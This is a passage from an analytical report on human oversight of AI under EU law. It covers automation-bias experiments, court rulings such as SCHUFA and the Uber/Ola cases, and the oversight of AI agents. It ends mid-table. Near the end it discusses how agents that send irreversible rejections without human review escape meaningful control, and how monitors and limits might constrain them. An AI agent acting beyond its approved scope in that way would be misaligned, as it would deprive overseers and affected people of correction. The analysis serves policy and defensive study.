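Over-reliance on AI appears among fact-checkers, clinicians and the radiologists whom the EDPS describes, so a bank has no good reason to assume that its officers are immune. But these results are a less reliable guide to how many faults the officers would miss. In the May 2026 study, the AI was wrong on 62 per cent of the hard questions. A usable credit model is wrong far less often, and people who rarely meet a fault may stop looking for one.

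Real overseers also have colleagues, targets and a memory of earlier cases. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of hiring decisions made by humans, by AI and by both together, despite extensive research on fair algorithms. Long observational studies of overseers at work are even rarer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Langer and Baum, 2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, and found that interface design could support some characteristics of the job but not others. The sample was too small to establish an error rate, but the study was long enough to show how the work changed over time.

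The largest gap in this evidence concerns autonomy. Every experiment described here showed a person one case, or one pair of applicants, at a time. This resembles the loan officer's task, but the results reveal very little about the dashboard team, whose success depends on noticing a pattern. Baum and Laux would say that the experiments test gates and not switches. The sceptics' evidence is therefore strongest against human approval of each decision, which fits Green's definition of oversight as judgement at the moment when an algorithm makes a specific prediction.

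### Testing oversight by experiment

The EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what an oversight checklist might contain, such as telling the overseer about automation bias, training the overseer and giving the system a stop button. A checklist cannot show that oversight improves outcomes, because a bank could tick every item while its officers confirmed whatever the system showed them.

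Langer and colleagues contrast this with an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set period and researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. At the bank, researchers could take old loan files they have carefully checked and plant faults in some of them, for example by recording parental leave as unemployment. They would randomly assign officers to a screen with or without case-level explanations, then count the planted faults each group catches and the sound outputs each group overturns.

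The EDPS pointed out that a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Planting faults also avoids this difficulty, because the bank can check a planted fault against facts it already has, such as whether an applicant on parental leave had a job.

The test would require many files. Suppose that explanations raise the share of faults that officers catch from 50 to 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, researchers need about 93 planted faults for each screen. That requires 930 files per screen if one file in ten contains a fault, and 9,300 if one in a hundred does. The real number would be higher, because some officers catch more faults than others, so several faults reviewed by the same officer provide less information than the same number reviewed by different officers. Researchers could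 use fewer files by planting faults in a larger share of them, but officers who keep finding faults will probably look harder than they do at work.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* examines whether AI models can stand in for human participants in studies of explanations, which would make testing much cheaper. On one of the two tasks borrowed from Chen and colleagues, the models did so well unaided that advice had little room to improve their performance. That is a serious drawback if AI models are to replace the officers in a test of automation bias, because the tester wants to know how a tired person behaves.

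Some oversight decisions have no agreed correct answer to test against. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from other work by Langer, in which a provider adopts an 80 per cent rule like that of the US equal employment agency. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the rule, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who lets the result stand may be biased, or may recognise that the difference means little in such a small sample, and EU discrimination law sets no fixed threshold for judging the decision.

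Automation bias would be harder to prove in court than in an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it is rarely possible to tell from a single decision whether automation bias affected it. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps in the logs.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", though they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the expense on every high-risk system. As a compromise, they want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist that psychologists have verified. Langer and colleagues propose starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the checklist results are unclear. They do not settle how often to repeat the test, for instance after a system update or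 a change of staff, and they worry about small companies that have no compliance department.

Green would make the organisation responsible for showing that human oversight works. Researchers would test the oversight arrangement first on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who will use it. The organisation would adopt the algorithm only if both tests went well, and would keep tracking overrides afterwards. Article 14 does not expressly require this, but a provider that had run such tests could use the data to argue that its oversight is "effective".

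The result would also show whether to put explanations on the officer's screen. If officers caught 70 per cent of the planted faults with explanations and 50 per cent without, and overturned no more sound outputs, the provider should write the explanations into its instructions for use. If they caught only 35 per cent with explanations, the provider would have good reason to leave the explanations off the screen.

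## What courts have said about opaque systems and nominal human control

Judges rarely have an experiment of this kind to rely on, so they decide from documents and testimony whether a person really controlled a decision, often years after it took effect. Because Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet, the rulings come from data protection, airline security and administrative law. Some suggest that a person who cannot learn why a system produced its output does not control it, while others give people a right to an explanation because no person controlled the decision.

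### Airline passengers and self-learning systems

The EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive requires airlines to send booking records to a national passenger information unit, which screens them for signs of terrorism and serious crime. A program compares the records with databases of wanted people, or with criteria the unit has set in advance. If the program finds a match, an official must review it individually before the unit passes the passenger's details to the police or another authority. A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, and the CJEU upheld the directive but read it narrowly.

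The individual review is important in this scheme because most of the program's matches are wrong. The court cited figures showing that officials rejected at least five out of every six matches in 2018 and 2019.

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this excludes machine learning "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. So far the reasoning rests only on the word "pre-determined", because criteria that a system changes by itself were not determined in advance.

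The court's broader reason was that AI is opaque, so it "might be impossible to understand the reason why a given program" had produced a match. Self-learning technology would therefore be "liable to render redundant the individual review of positive matches", even though an official would still carry it out. Passengers might also lose their right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, particularly if they wanted to challenge a match as discriminatory.

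Suppose one criterion flags passengers who pay cash for a one-way ticket less than a day before departure on a certain route. An official who knows the criterion can look for facts that support or dispel the suspicion. If a self-learning system reports only a match, the official can still check the passenger against police files. But the official cannot tell whether the match came from the cash payment or from a combination of facts that serves as a proxy for ethnic origin, and the court requires the official to rule out the proxy.

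This is the best support in EU case law for the view that oversight requires explanation. The explanation is case-level, since the court asks why a program arrived at one match. However, only one of the official's two tasks clearly depends on the program's reasons. The official can use other evidence to decide whether there is a reasonable suspicion against a passenger, and must drop the match if there is no such evidence. But to decide whether the screening discriminates, the official needs to know what it was based on. The court was also cautious, saying that the technology "might" be impossible to understand and "may" deprive people of a remedy.

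It is unclear how many systems the ruling would exclude. Engineers train most credit-scoring models on past loans, approve them and leave them unchanged until the next refit. Such a model does not modify its criteria "without human intervention or review", so the first reason does not apply to it. The second reason, opacity, still applies, because a neural network is just as opaque after its weights stop changing. If a court relied on the first reason, it would ban only systems that keep learning while in use, but if it relied on the second, it would have to reject opaque models in general, at least for this kind of screening.

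The court did not ask for the same explanation for everyone.

| Who | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Reviewing official | Apply clear and objective review criteria to each match, and check that the screening does not discriminate |
| Passenger, before going to court | Understand how the criteria and programs work, without necessarily seeing them, so as to decide whether to sue |
| Judge | Examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs operate |
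| Passenger, in court | Examine the same material, unless this would threaten state security |
| Data protection officer | Access all the data that the unit processes, including the criteria and databases |

Passengers must also be able to understand the criteria officials use to review matches, so they can claim an explanation of the human check as well as the program. Affected persons can claim the same under Article 86 of the AI Act if "the role of the AI system" includes what the officer did with its output.

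The court also said that, where relevant, the authorities must prefer the result of the individual review to that of the automated processing. Article 14 of the AI Act lets overseers override a system but contains no such rule. The court's rule protects an official who rejects a match, but it does not stop officials from accepting every match without thinking.

### A score that is already a decision

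In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the only human who could have been in control worked for a different company from the one that ran the scoring system. A lender had refused a loan to a customer, OQ, after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some that was allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

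The CJEU (2023) found that SCHUFA's credit score met every condition of Article 22 of the GDPR. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and a machine had calculated the score. The score's effect was significant because, as the German court had found, a poor one led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A credit agency therefore makes an automated decision just by calculating a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it and it plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

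SCHUFA's argument would have left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency claimed that it made no decision, so it would have owed OQ no information about the logic of its score. If a bank clerk had then looked at the score and clicked "refuse", the bank could have used this nominal involvement to say that a human had decided. That would have taken the refusal outside Article 22 and removed OQ's right to information from the bank too. Yet the clerk could not have told OQ why the score was low, because SCHUFA had not told the bank.

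The clerk is an illustration, and the CJEU's reasoning applies even if the bank has none. The court described the "lacuna in legal protection" as a gap between an agency and its client. A fully automated bank would owe the customer information about the score, but "generally does not have it". The court also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by splitting a decision between them.

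The court closed the gap by treating the score as the decision, which makes the agency responsible for explaining it and offering human intervention. An agency employee who reviews OQ's score can look up the factors and correct false data, but the power to grant the loan belongs to the bank's clerk, who does not know the factors. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the employee has epistemic access and the clerk has causal power, and the ruling does not give both to one person.

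The judgment also does not make explanation a condition of human control. Once the court counted the score itself as the decision, what the clerk did no longer mattered, so the court never asked what a clerk would need to know to control the decision. The judgment better supports the view that explanation and oversight are separate safeguards. OQ is entitled to information because a machine produced the score without human involvement, whether or not anybody could have supervised the machine.

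The ruling has two further limits. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the German court's description of how banks use the scores. Another national court could find that its lenders treat a score as one factor among many. The ruling also concerns a score that one company sends to another. In the loan example, the bank runs the scoring system itself, so no third party draws strongly on the score. If the bank's officer merely confirms the system's result, the applicant has to argue that the bank's own decision was solely automated, which *SCHUFA* does not directly settle.

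MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* says the judgment opens the way to a general legal requirement of explainability in credit scoring and elsewhere. This is somewhat overstated, since the information is owed to the person scored, not to the bank employee who uses the score. But the prediction was right for credit agencies, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* later required one to explain its result in an individual case.

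### Uber, Ola and the symbolic review

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought the question of nominal human control before the Dutch courts. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), a case summary, describes how Uber told drivers it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. They could no longer work through Uber and lost a significant part of their income. There had been no personal contact. The drivers asked for the data and the reasoning behind the decision.

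According to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber replied that its software only detected signs of fraud and that people decided whether to deactivate accounts. The company said a specialised team investigated each case using internal protocols and its own experience, and that Uber deactivated an account only if two employees agreed. In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation, found "meaningful human intervention", and concluded that the decisions were not solely automated.

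In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. It examined the reviews and concluded that they were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, 2023). The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and the drivers were entitled to an explanation.

Two people had apparently approved each deactivation, the same number that Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires to verify a remote biometric match. The Dutch ruling suggests that two approvals alone will not satisfy a court.

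The appeal court found the review symbolic for reasons other than the employees' lack of an explanation from Uber's software. Signing off at once is just as symbolic when the reviewer has a full list of suspicious trips as when they have only a red flag. But a reviewer who phones the driver may catch a mistake even if the software gives no explanation. For example, if the system flags forty very short trips as an attempt to collect bonuses, the driver might explain that they were hospital shuttles during a train strike. The reviewer would then not need to know how the system weighed trip length.

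In these rulings, as in *SCHUFA*, the absence of human control creates a right to an explanation. The appeal court did not say that the reviewers needed an explanation to be in control.

### What the companies had to disclose

In Ola's case, the district court had already ordered the company to communicate "the main assessment criteria and their role in the automated decision" (EU Law Analysis, 2021), so that drivers could understand the decisions and check whether the processing was correct and lawful. Three years later, Article 86 of the AI Act used very similar words, referring to the "role" of a system and the "main elements" of a decision. The Dutch court was describing what the GDPR required, and it did not order Ola to disclose the algorithm itself.

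The appeal court went further. In three judgments, it largely granted the drivers' requests for information (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, annotation in Dutch). The judgments recognised a right to meaningful information about the logic of systems that match drivers with passengers, detect fraud and set prices dynamically, according to *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*, a summary by the University of Amsterdam's information law institute (IViR). One of the Uber cases also concerned how the company calculated drivers' average ratings, according to WageIndicator.

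Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected trade secrecy as a ground for the companies to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. The CJEU later set out a more cautious procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a court or regulator sees the disputed material and weighs the competing interests.

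The explanation a driver needs depends on the decision they are questioning. A driver accused of fraud needs a case-level explanation that identifies which trips looked suspicious. A driver who suspects that the matching system gives the best trips to others needs to know what the system generally rewards, because an explanation of one trip would tell them little. Neither explanation improves the Uber fraud team's review procedure, but a driver who knows which trips looked suspicious can supply evidence that the team never looked for.

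In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 to two drivers, from the United Kingdom and Portugal, because it had not complied with the April ruling. Faragher (2023) reports in *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers* that a further €4,000 would accrue for each additional day. At that rate, €584,000 corresponds to 146 days of delay.

*Automated decisions*, an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch data protection authority has also fined Uber nearly €825 million. The Dutch authority found that Uber had automatically deactivated accounts for suspected fraud and low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". This is an easier case than the one before the appeal court, because if nobody reviewed a deactivation, the regulator does not have to decide whether human involvement was meaningful.

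### Proving that human control was nominal

To apply the phrases "draws strongly" and "purely symbolic", a court must measure how much the system influenced the human's decision. The obvious evidence is how often the human agrees with the system, but that rate can overstate or understate the influence.

To show how much a bank relies on credit scores, a comparison has to hold the applicants' other circumstances constant. Suppose a bank refuses 95 out of 100 applicants with low scores and 90 out of 100 with better scores but the same income and debts. The score accounts for only about five of the 95 refusals, because the bank would have refused most of these applicants anyway.

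The same problem arises with a reviewer who confirms 98 out of 100 fraud flags. The reviewer may have examined every flag carefully if 98 were correct, but approved at least 18 false accusations if only 80 were. Without knowing how many flags were correct, a court cannot tell from the confirmation rate whether the reviewer checked them carefully.

Courts will therefore need evidence of how the review worked, such as how long employees spent on each file, what they could see, whether they had authority to disagree and whether they contacted the person. A controlled test with planted errors, such as Langer and colleagues propose, would be even better evidence. In the Uber case, the district court relied on the company's explanation of its procedure. Under the appeal court's approach, such an explanation is not enough when the facts do not support it.

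This approach also reduces the incentive to hire someone just to approve the system's decisions. A company that wants to avoid Article 22 has to pay for a review that could change them. But it may not want to disclose much about how the review works, since a record showing that reviewers confirmed decisions in three minutes would help the applicant's case.

### French and Italian administrative law

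In June 2018, the French Constitutional Council linked human control and explanation for decisions by public authorities. Its decision 2018-765 DC reviewed the law that adapted French data protection rules to the GDPR. The law allowed authorities to take individual decisions entirely by algorithm, and the Council accepted this because the law attached safeguards. An authority has to tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, explain the algorithm's main characteristics. People can appeal to the authority, which may not then decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data.

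The Council added that the authority must have enough command of the algorithm, and of changes to it, to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. It concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The same applies to an algorithm whose principles the authority must by law keep secret.

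The Council said that officials need to control the algorithm in order to explain it. This reverses the argument that oversight requires explanation, because it makes human control a means of providing the explanation that officials owe. A tax office that lets a program rewrite its rules every night cannot tell a taxpayer which rule applied on a given day, but one that tests and approves every change can.

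The French rule leaves more room for machine learning than the CJEU's judgment on passenger records, because it allows a system to revise its rules if the authority approves the revisions. However, an official could approve a new version of a neural network after reading its error rates and still be unable to explain a decision in detail. Using that version would comply with the ban on unapproved changes but breach the duty to explain decisions, from which the Council derived the ban.

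The rule applies only when an algorithm is the exclusive basis of a decision, so it has the same weakness as Article 22 of the GDPR. An authority could assign an official to sign each decision and argue that the rule no longer applied. A French court would then have to decide the same question as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal.

The Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, developed its doctrine in cases about school teachers. The education ministry had used a program to assign teachers to posts across the country, and it sent some far from home, to places that did not match their preferences. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council allowed authorities to use algorithms but required them to make the algorithm knowable, including who wrote it, how they developed it, how it reaches a decision, what priorities it applies and what data it uses. A technical formula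 alone is not enough, because people and judges must be able to recognise the legal rule behind it.

In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the Council set out this principle alongside two others. One forbids algorithmic discrimination. The other, non-exclusivity, requires a human contribution that can check, validate or refute the automated decision. The Council also held that companies that supply such tools to public authorities accept the transparency that comes with public power.

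Suppose the program sends a teacher with 40 points to a school 900 kilometres away, while a colleague with 30 points gets a post in their home town. If the rule is that points come first, the teacher can show that something went wrong, and an official who knows the rule can see the mistake and refute the assignment. The same explanation serves both of them here because the program applies a rule that people wrote and can state in a sentence.

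The Italian principles are less closely connected to each other than the French ones, because the Council required both knowability and a human contribution without deriving either from the other. An official can sometimes refute a decision without knowing how the program reached it, for example by noticing that a teacher's home address is wrong. The cases also did not test whether a neural network could ever be knowable in the sense the Council intended, because the ministry's program sorted teachers by fixed criteria.

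Non-exclusivity also goes further than the French safeguards, which require human involvement only on appeal. A ministry that followed both doctrines would need someone who could refute each decision before anyone appealed it.

### The Bulgarian references on Article 86

The Sofia District Court has asked the CJEU about the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act in two disputes, neither of which fits the article well. In *Yettel Bulgaria*, case C-806/24, a mobile phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer objected to the automatic calculation of the charges and, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, argued that Article 86 covered the billing system.

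*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists 17 questions, many about compensation clauses and subscription fees. The questions on Article 86 include whether customers may learn which algorithm and parameters produced their invoices. The Sofia court also asks whether a judge can demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm", and whether automated decisions are "subject to human review by a judge".

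A judge who reviews an invoice has to determine whether the amount is right, and may need more information than the customer does. Source code may not be very useful for this, because the tariff, the contract and a list of the charges will usually reveal a mistake much sooner. A judge is a poor substitute for an overseer under Article 14, because the review begins only after someone sues and concerns only one customer's bill. If the billing program overcharges 50,000 customers by €2, few of them will go to court.

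The dispute also seems to fall outside Article 86, because Annex III does not mention telephone billing and a program that multiplies minutes by a tariff may not be an AI system. Even a generous reading of "clear and meaningful explanations" would not help a customer whom the article does not cover.

The second reference, *DZI*, case C-245/25, concerns human control more directly. In a dispute between two insurers, the court's expert used software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The makers did not intend the software for the EU market, but the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its results against professional knowledge.

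EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reproduces the ten questions. One is whether "the right to an explanation is satisfied if the expert has verified the outcome" using skill and experience. Another is whether it is enough that the expert reviewed the result and changed the software's default settings. A third is whether the expert must give a full account of every calculation, even elementary ones that reveal nothing about the dispute.

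Some arithmetic shows why checking a result and explaining it are different things. Suppose that the software estimates a car's speed before braking at 68 km/h. The car left skid marks 25 metres long and came to a halt. The expert can estimate the speed independently with a standard formula:

v = √(2 × μ × g × d)

Here μ is the friction between tyres and road, g is gravitational acceleration and d is the length of the skid. With a friction value of 0.7, typical of dry asphalt, the speed is √(2 × 0.7 × 9.81 × 25) ≈ 18.5 metres per second, or about 67 km/h. The expert confirms the software's figure.

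The expert had real control over the result without knowing how the simulation works. But if the report states only that an experienced professional verified 68 km/h, the losing insurer has nothing to challenge. If it includes the calculation, the insurer can object that the road was wet. With a friction value of 0.4, the same marks indicate about 50 km/h, which could decide who pays.

Verification alone should therefore not satisfy the right to an explanation. The expert also has to tell the parties how the result was checked and what assumptions the check depends on, but would not have to explain the whole program. In cases like this one, the expert's own calculation justifies the result better than a description of the software would, provided the calculation covers the point in dispute. A loan officer, by contrast, has no comparable formula for checking a score of 11 per cent.

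EU Law Radar compares the case with *SCHUFA* and suggests asking whether the court draws strongly on an output that neither judge nor expert produced. Under that test, the expert's signature would prove very little. It also argues that courts will hardly be able to use proprietary software if the expert must disclose the full algorithm, but that otherwise the software licence will determine how much anyone can explain. The approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers a middle way, at least by analogy.

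Article 86 fits these questions poorly because it contains no general right to human oversight, although the Sofia court writes as if it did. The software's high-risk status is also doubtful. Point 8 of Annex III covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law. According to EU Law Radar, a literal reading excludes an expert's software, but errors and opacity are no less dangerous to the parties when the expert uses the system instead of the judge.

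### The objection that the Act did not yet apply

The Sofia court sent its first reference in November 2024, more than 20 months before Article 86 was due to apply on 2 August 2026. The CJEU does not give advice on future law. It presumes that a national court's questions are relevant, but may refuse to answer if the problem is hypothetical or unrelated to the actual dispute. Article 86 cannot affect who has to pay a phone bill from 2024, so a question about it looks hypothetical. In May, Smith (2026) concluded in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither reference could succeed on Article 86, "at least not yet", and thought that both also had problems unrelated to timing.

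The Sofia court anticipated the objection in *DZI*, asking whether a national court may refer questions about a regulation that is in force but not yet applicable, and whether the AI Act can cover legal relationships that began earlier and still have effects. The arrival of August 2026 does not settle either question, because it is disputed whether Article 86 applies to existing systems.

The objection is nevertheless weaker in *DZI* than in *Yettel*. The phone company had already issued its invoices, so any automated decision about them was complete. In *DZI*, the decision that will rely on the software's output is the Sofia court's own judgment, which is still to come. If the article applies at all to an expert's simulation, it arguably applies to a judgment delivered after August 2026.

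The Sofia court referred the *Yettel* dispute to the CJEU a second time in July 2025, as case C-502/25. The CJEU dismissed that reference as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the reference contained too little information about why an answer was necessary and how the EU provisions related to national law. The date of the Act was not the ground for dismissal. The original reference may already have ended without an answer, since national courts do not usually refer the same dispute again while their first questions are pending, but Smith still treated it as a live case in May 2026. EU Law Radar listed *DZI* as pending in August 2026.

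### How far the rulings reach

| Ruling | Is explanation a condition of human control? | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| *Ligue des droits humains* | Largely, for the individual review of a match | Passenger screening under the PNR Directive |
| *SCHUFA* | No; the score counts as a decision whatever the lender's staff know | Across the EU, where another company draws strongly on a score |
| Uber and Ola | No; a symbolic review leaves the right to an explanation intact | The Netherlands, though it interprets the GDPR |
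| French Constitutional Council | No; control is a condition of explanation | French administrative decisions made solely by algorithm |
| Italian Council of State | Both are required, but neither rests expressly on the other | Italian administrative decisions |

It is settled that a credit agency cannot avoid its GDPR duties by pointing to a lender that follows its scores. The CJEU has made no comparable ruling on how much a loan officer must do within a single bank, although the Amsterdam judgment is a sensible guide. The exclusion of self-learning systems depends on the word "pre-determined" in one directive, and the AI Act contains no equivalent. The court's concern about effective remedies rests on the Charter, so lawyers can more easily apply it to policing, migration and other areas where authorities rely on opaque systems.

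The passenger records case is a precedent for the necessity view, but a narrow one. The official reviewing matches had to rule out discrimination in each one before the authorities acted, so the judgment gives little support to the claim that every overseer of every system needs explanations of individual cases. The separate-safeguards view better explains *SCHUFA* and the Uber rulings, because in both the affected person could demand an explanation even though no human had exercised meaningful control.

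The Amsterdam ruling gives sceptics some support, because the judges did not accept that two employees amounted to oversight just because the company had a procedure for them. But no court in these cases examined whether reviewers who receive explanations make fewer mistakes. The CJEU said that opacity could make individual review pointless because of what a reviewer would be unable to know. The experiments suggest that reviewers who have that information may still approve the wrong result.

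The justification view has the widest support. Passengers must be able to decide whether to sue, Ola's drivers must be able to check whether the processing was lawful, and Italian teachers must be able to recognise the rule that sent them to a distant school. In each case, the court judged the explanation by whether it let the affected person challenge the decision. The French Council even required human control of the algorithm so that the authority could give the person the explanation it owes them.

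## Overseeing and explaining AI agents

Most of the systems in those cases produced a single result about a person, such as a match, a score or a fraud flag. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and choosing what to do next with little human direction. Some of those steps affect people immediately and may be hard to undo by the time anyone sees the final result.

### A recruitment agent

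Suppose a company needs a payroll accountant. It gives an agent the job description, access to professional networks and an email account. The agent finds 500 people, writes to 200 of them and questions the 120 who reply. It ranks these 120, sends 112 of them a rejection and puts the top eight on a shortlist, which is all the hiring manager sees.

One candidate has a Portuguese qualification equivalent to the certificate in the job description. The candidate mentions it when the agent asks about the certificate, but the agent records "no certificate". Every later step relies on that note. The candidate ranks 63rd and is rejected.

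Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes this kind of failure in its February 2026 guidance on agents. An agent that mistakes incomplete data for complete draws wrong conclusions and acts on them, so accuracy falls as tasks get longer. If the agent takes 20 steps per candidate and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a case with no errors is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. About 22 of the 120 candidates' cases would have at least one error, though many of these errors would not change the outcome.

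### Where the decision occurs

The manager picks one person from eight but knows nothing about the 112 people the agent rejected. According to Cutter, regulators regard human involvement as meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. On that test, each of the 112 rejections is a solely automated decision, at the latest when the email goes out, even if the company says that a human made the whole selection.

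The decision may come earlier, when the agent ranks the candidates. *SCHUFA* established that a score can be a decision, but that case involved two companies. Baum and Laux leave open whether a ranking counts as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. If it does, the company could not avoid Article 22 just by having the manager glance through the emails before they go out.

Article 22 permits such decisions only on limited grounds. The company would probably argue that automatic rejection is necessary for entering into a contract with whomever it hires. An employer with 20,000 applicants could make this argument more easily than one with 120, because a person could read 120 applicants' answers in a day or two.

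| Group | What the manager can correct | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 300 people the agent found but did not contact | The search criteria, for a later search | Their personal data and its source; an explanation only if being passed over affects them significantly enough |
| 112 people the agent questioned and rejected | Nothing before the email; afterwards, individual cases if candidates object | Under the GDPR, an explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the rejection; under Article 86 of the AI Act, the agent's role |
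| 7 people on the shortlist whom the manager turned down | The agent's ranking of the eight, and the final choice | An explanation under Article 86, if the manager relied on the ranking |

The candidate with the Portuguese qualification can also ask for a copy of their personal data, which should include the note "no certificate". The AEPD points out that an agent's memory and logs contain personal data, and that companies must configure both so people can exercise their rights. Article 86, once it applies, should entitle the candidate to learn that no person read their answers.

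Employers may not realise that they are making decisions of this kind. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded, in a passage quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". The UK has its own version of the GDPR, so this finding has no legal force in the EU, but hiring practices there are probably similar.

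### Who is responsible for a general-purpose agent

Annex III lists recruitment, and Angene (2026) writes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions. An agent that rejects 112 people clearly has that kind of influence.

Our company might instead use a general-purpose agent that also books travel and writes reports. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, treat such an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. Dividing the work between one agent that searches and another that ranks does not change the classification,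 because under the draft it depends on their combined purpose.

If the company uses the agent for recruitment when the provider has clearly excluded that use, the company may take on the provider's obligations. It would then have to ensure that people can oversee a model it did not build. Cutter warns that major vendors may not supply more detail about their models, in which case the company would have to decide what risk to accept based on the information it has.

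### What regulators expect

The AEPD treats an agent's autonomy as a choice that the controller makes, and must justify with evidence and document. It lists four arrangements:

- The agent proposes and the human acts.
- The agent and the human work together.
- The agent acts, and the human is consulted or gives approval.
- The agent acts and the human observes.

The company in the example chose something close to the last of these for the 112 rejections, but nobody was observing. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the AEPD does not think an agent falls under Article 22 merely because it is autonomous, and the article's usual conditions still apply.

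The AEPD recommends human approval before an agent takes sensitive actions, including irreversible ones, and gives sending communications as an example. A company that followed this advice would have someone approve each rejection. That person should have authority, training, independence and enough time for each decision.

The AEPD writes that the agent's decisions "must be explainable" so that the reviewer can exercise judgement. This is one of the clearest official statements of the view that oversight requires explanation. However, it appears in a list of points that the AEPD calls "advisable" to consider. The AEPD's example is software that lets the reviewer analyse the information the agent is using. Such software could show the candidate's reply beside the note "no certificate" without explaining anything about the model.

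The ICO is less confident that people can monitor a growing number of agents. Its *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, says it is unclear whether organisations will be able to do this effectively, and that they may have to use other agents as supervisors. It also describes a conflict between accuracy and accountability. Several specialised agents may make fewer mistakes than one general agent, but it is harder to tell what data they used and where they made a decision. The ICO still expects organisations to let people contest significant automated decisions and obtain human intervention.

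EU guidance on overseeing agents is less complete. The Commission's draft covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves compliance with the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. In June 2026 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact.

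### More explanation, more limits or less autonomy

Article 14(3) of the AI Act requires oversight measures to match a system's autonomy, but it does not specify what additional oversight a more autonomous system needs. One answer is more explanation, because a manager who sees less of the work needs a fuller account of it. However, a full account could take too long to review. At 20 steps for each of 120 candidates, the agent takes 2,400 steps, and a manager who spent 15 seconds on each would need ten hours. That would remove much of the reason for using the agent. A summary would take less time to review, but the manager would depend on whatever produced it to pick out the steps that mattered.

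Another answer is to limit what the agent may do. The company could let it search and ask approved questions but block it from sending rejections, and have it refer to a person any unexpected answer about qualifications. Baum and Laux call limits set in advance "anticipatory" oversight and suggest that they may still work when agents act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for people to watch them or review their work afterwards. But limits only prevent problems that somebody foresaw. If nobody at the company had thought of foreign qualifications, the agent might not have treated the Portuguese one as unexpected. And a person who had to approve 112 draft rejections might do so without reading them.

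The company could also reduce the agent's autonomy, for example by having it stop after the questions and leaving a recruiter to read the answers and rank the candidates. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), two groups that advise the Commission on science and ethics called in November for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards wherever a use of AI is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, but did not call for a general limit on autonomy.

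The wording of Article 14(3) fits limits on action best, because it refers to "measures", and a block on outgoing rejections is plainly a measure. A tool that explains the ranking could also be one, but the paragraph does not give it priority. Article 14(3) sets no maximum level of autonomy, but Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system effectively. If no available measure achieves this, the provider must make the system less autonomous or not sell it for that use.

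### Logs, stated reasoning and internal activity

A manager who wants to know why the agent ranked a candidate 63rd has three possible sources.

| Source | What it shows | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | What the agent read, recorded and sent, which tools it used and when | Usually reliable about the events it covers, if nobody can alter it |
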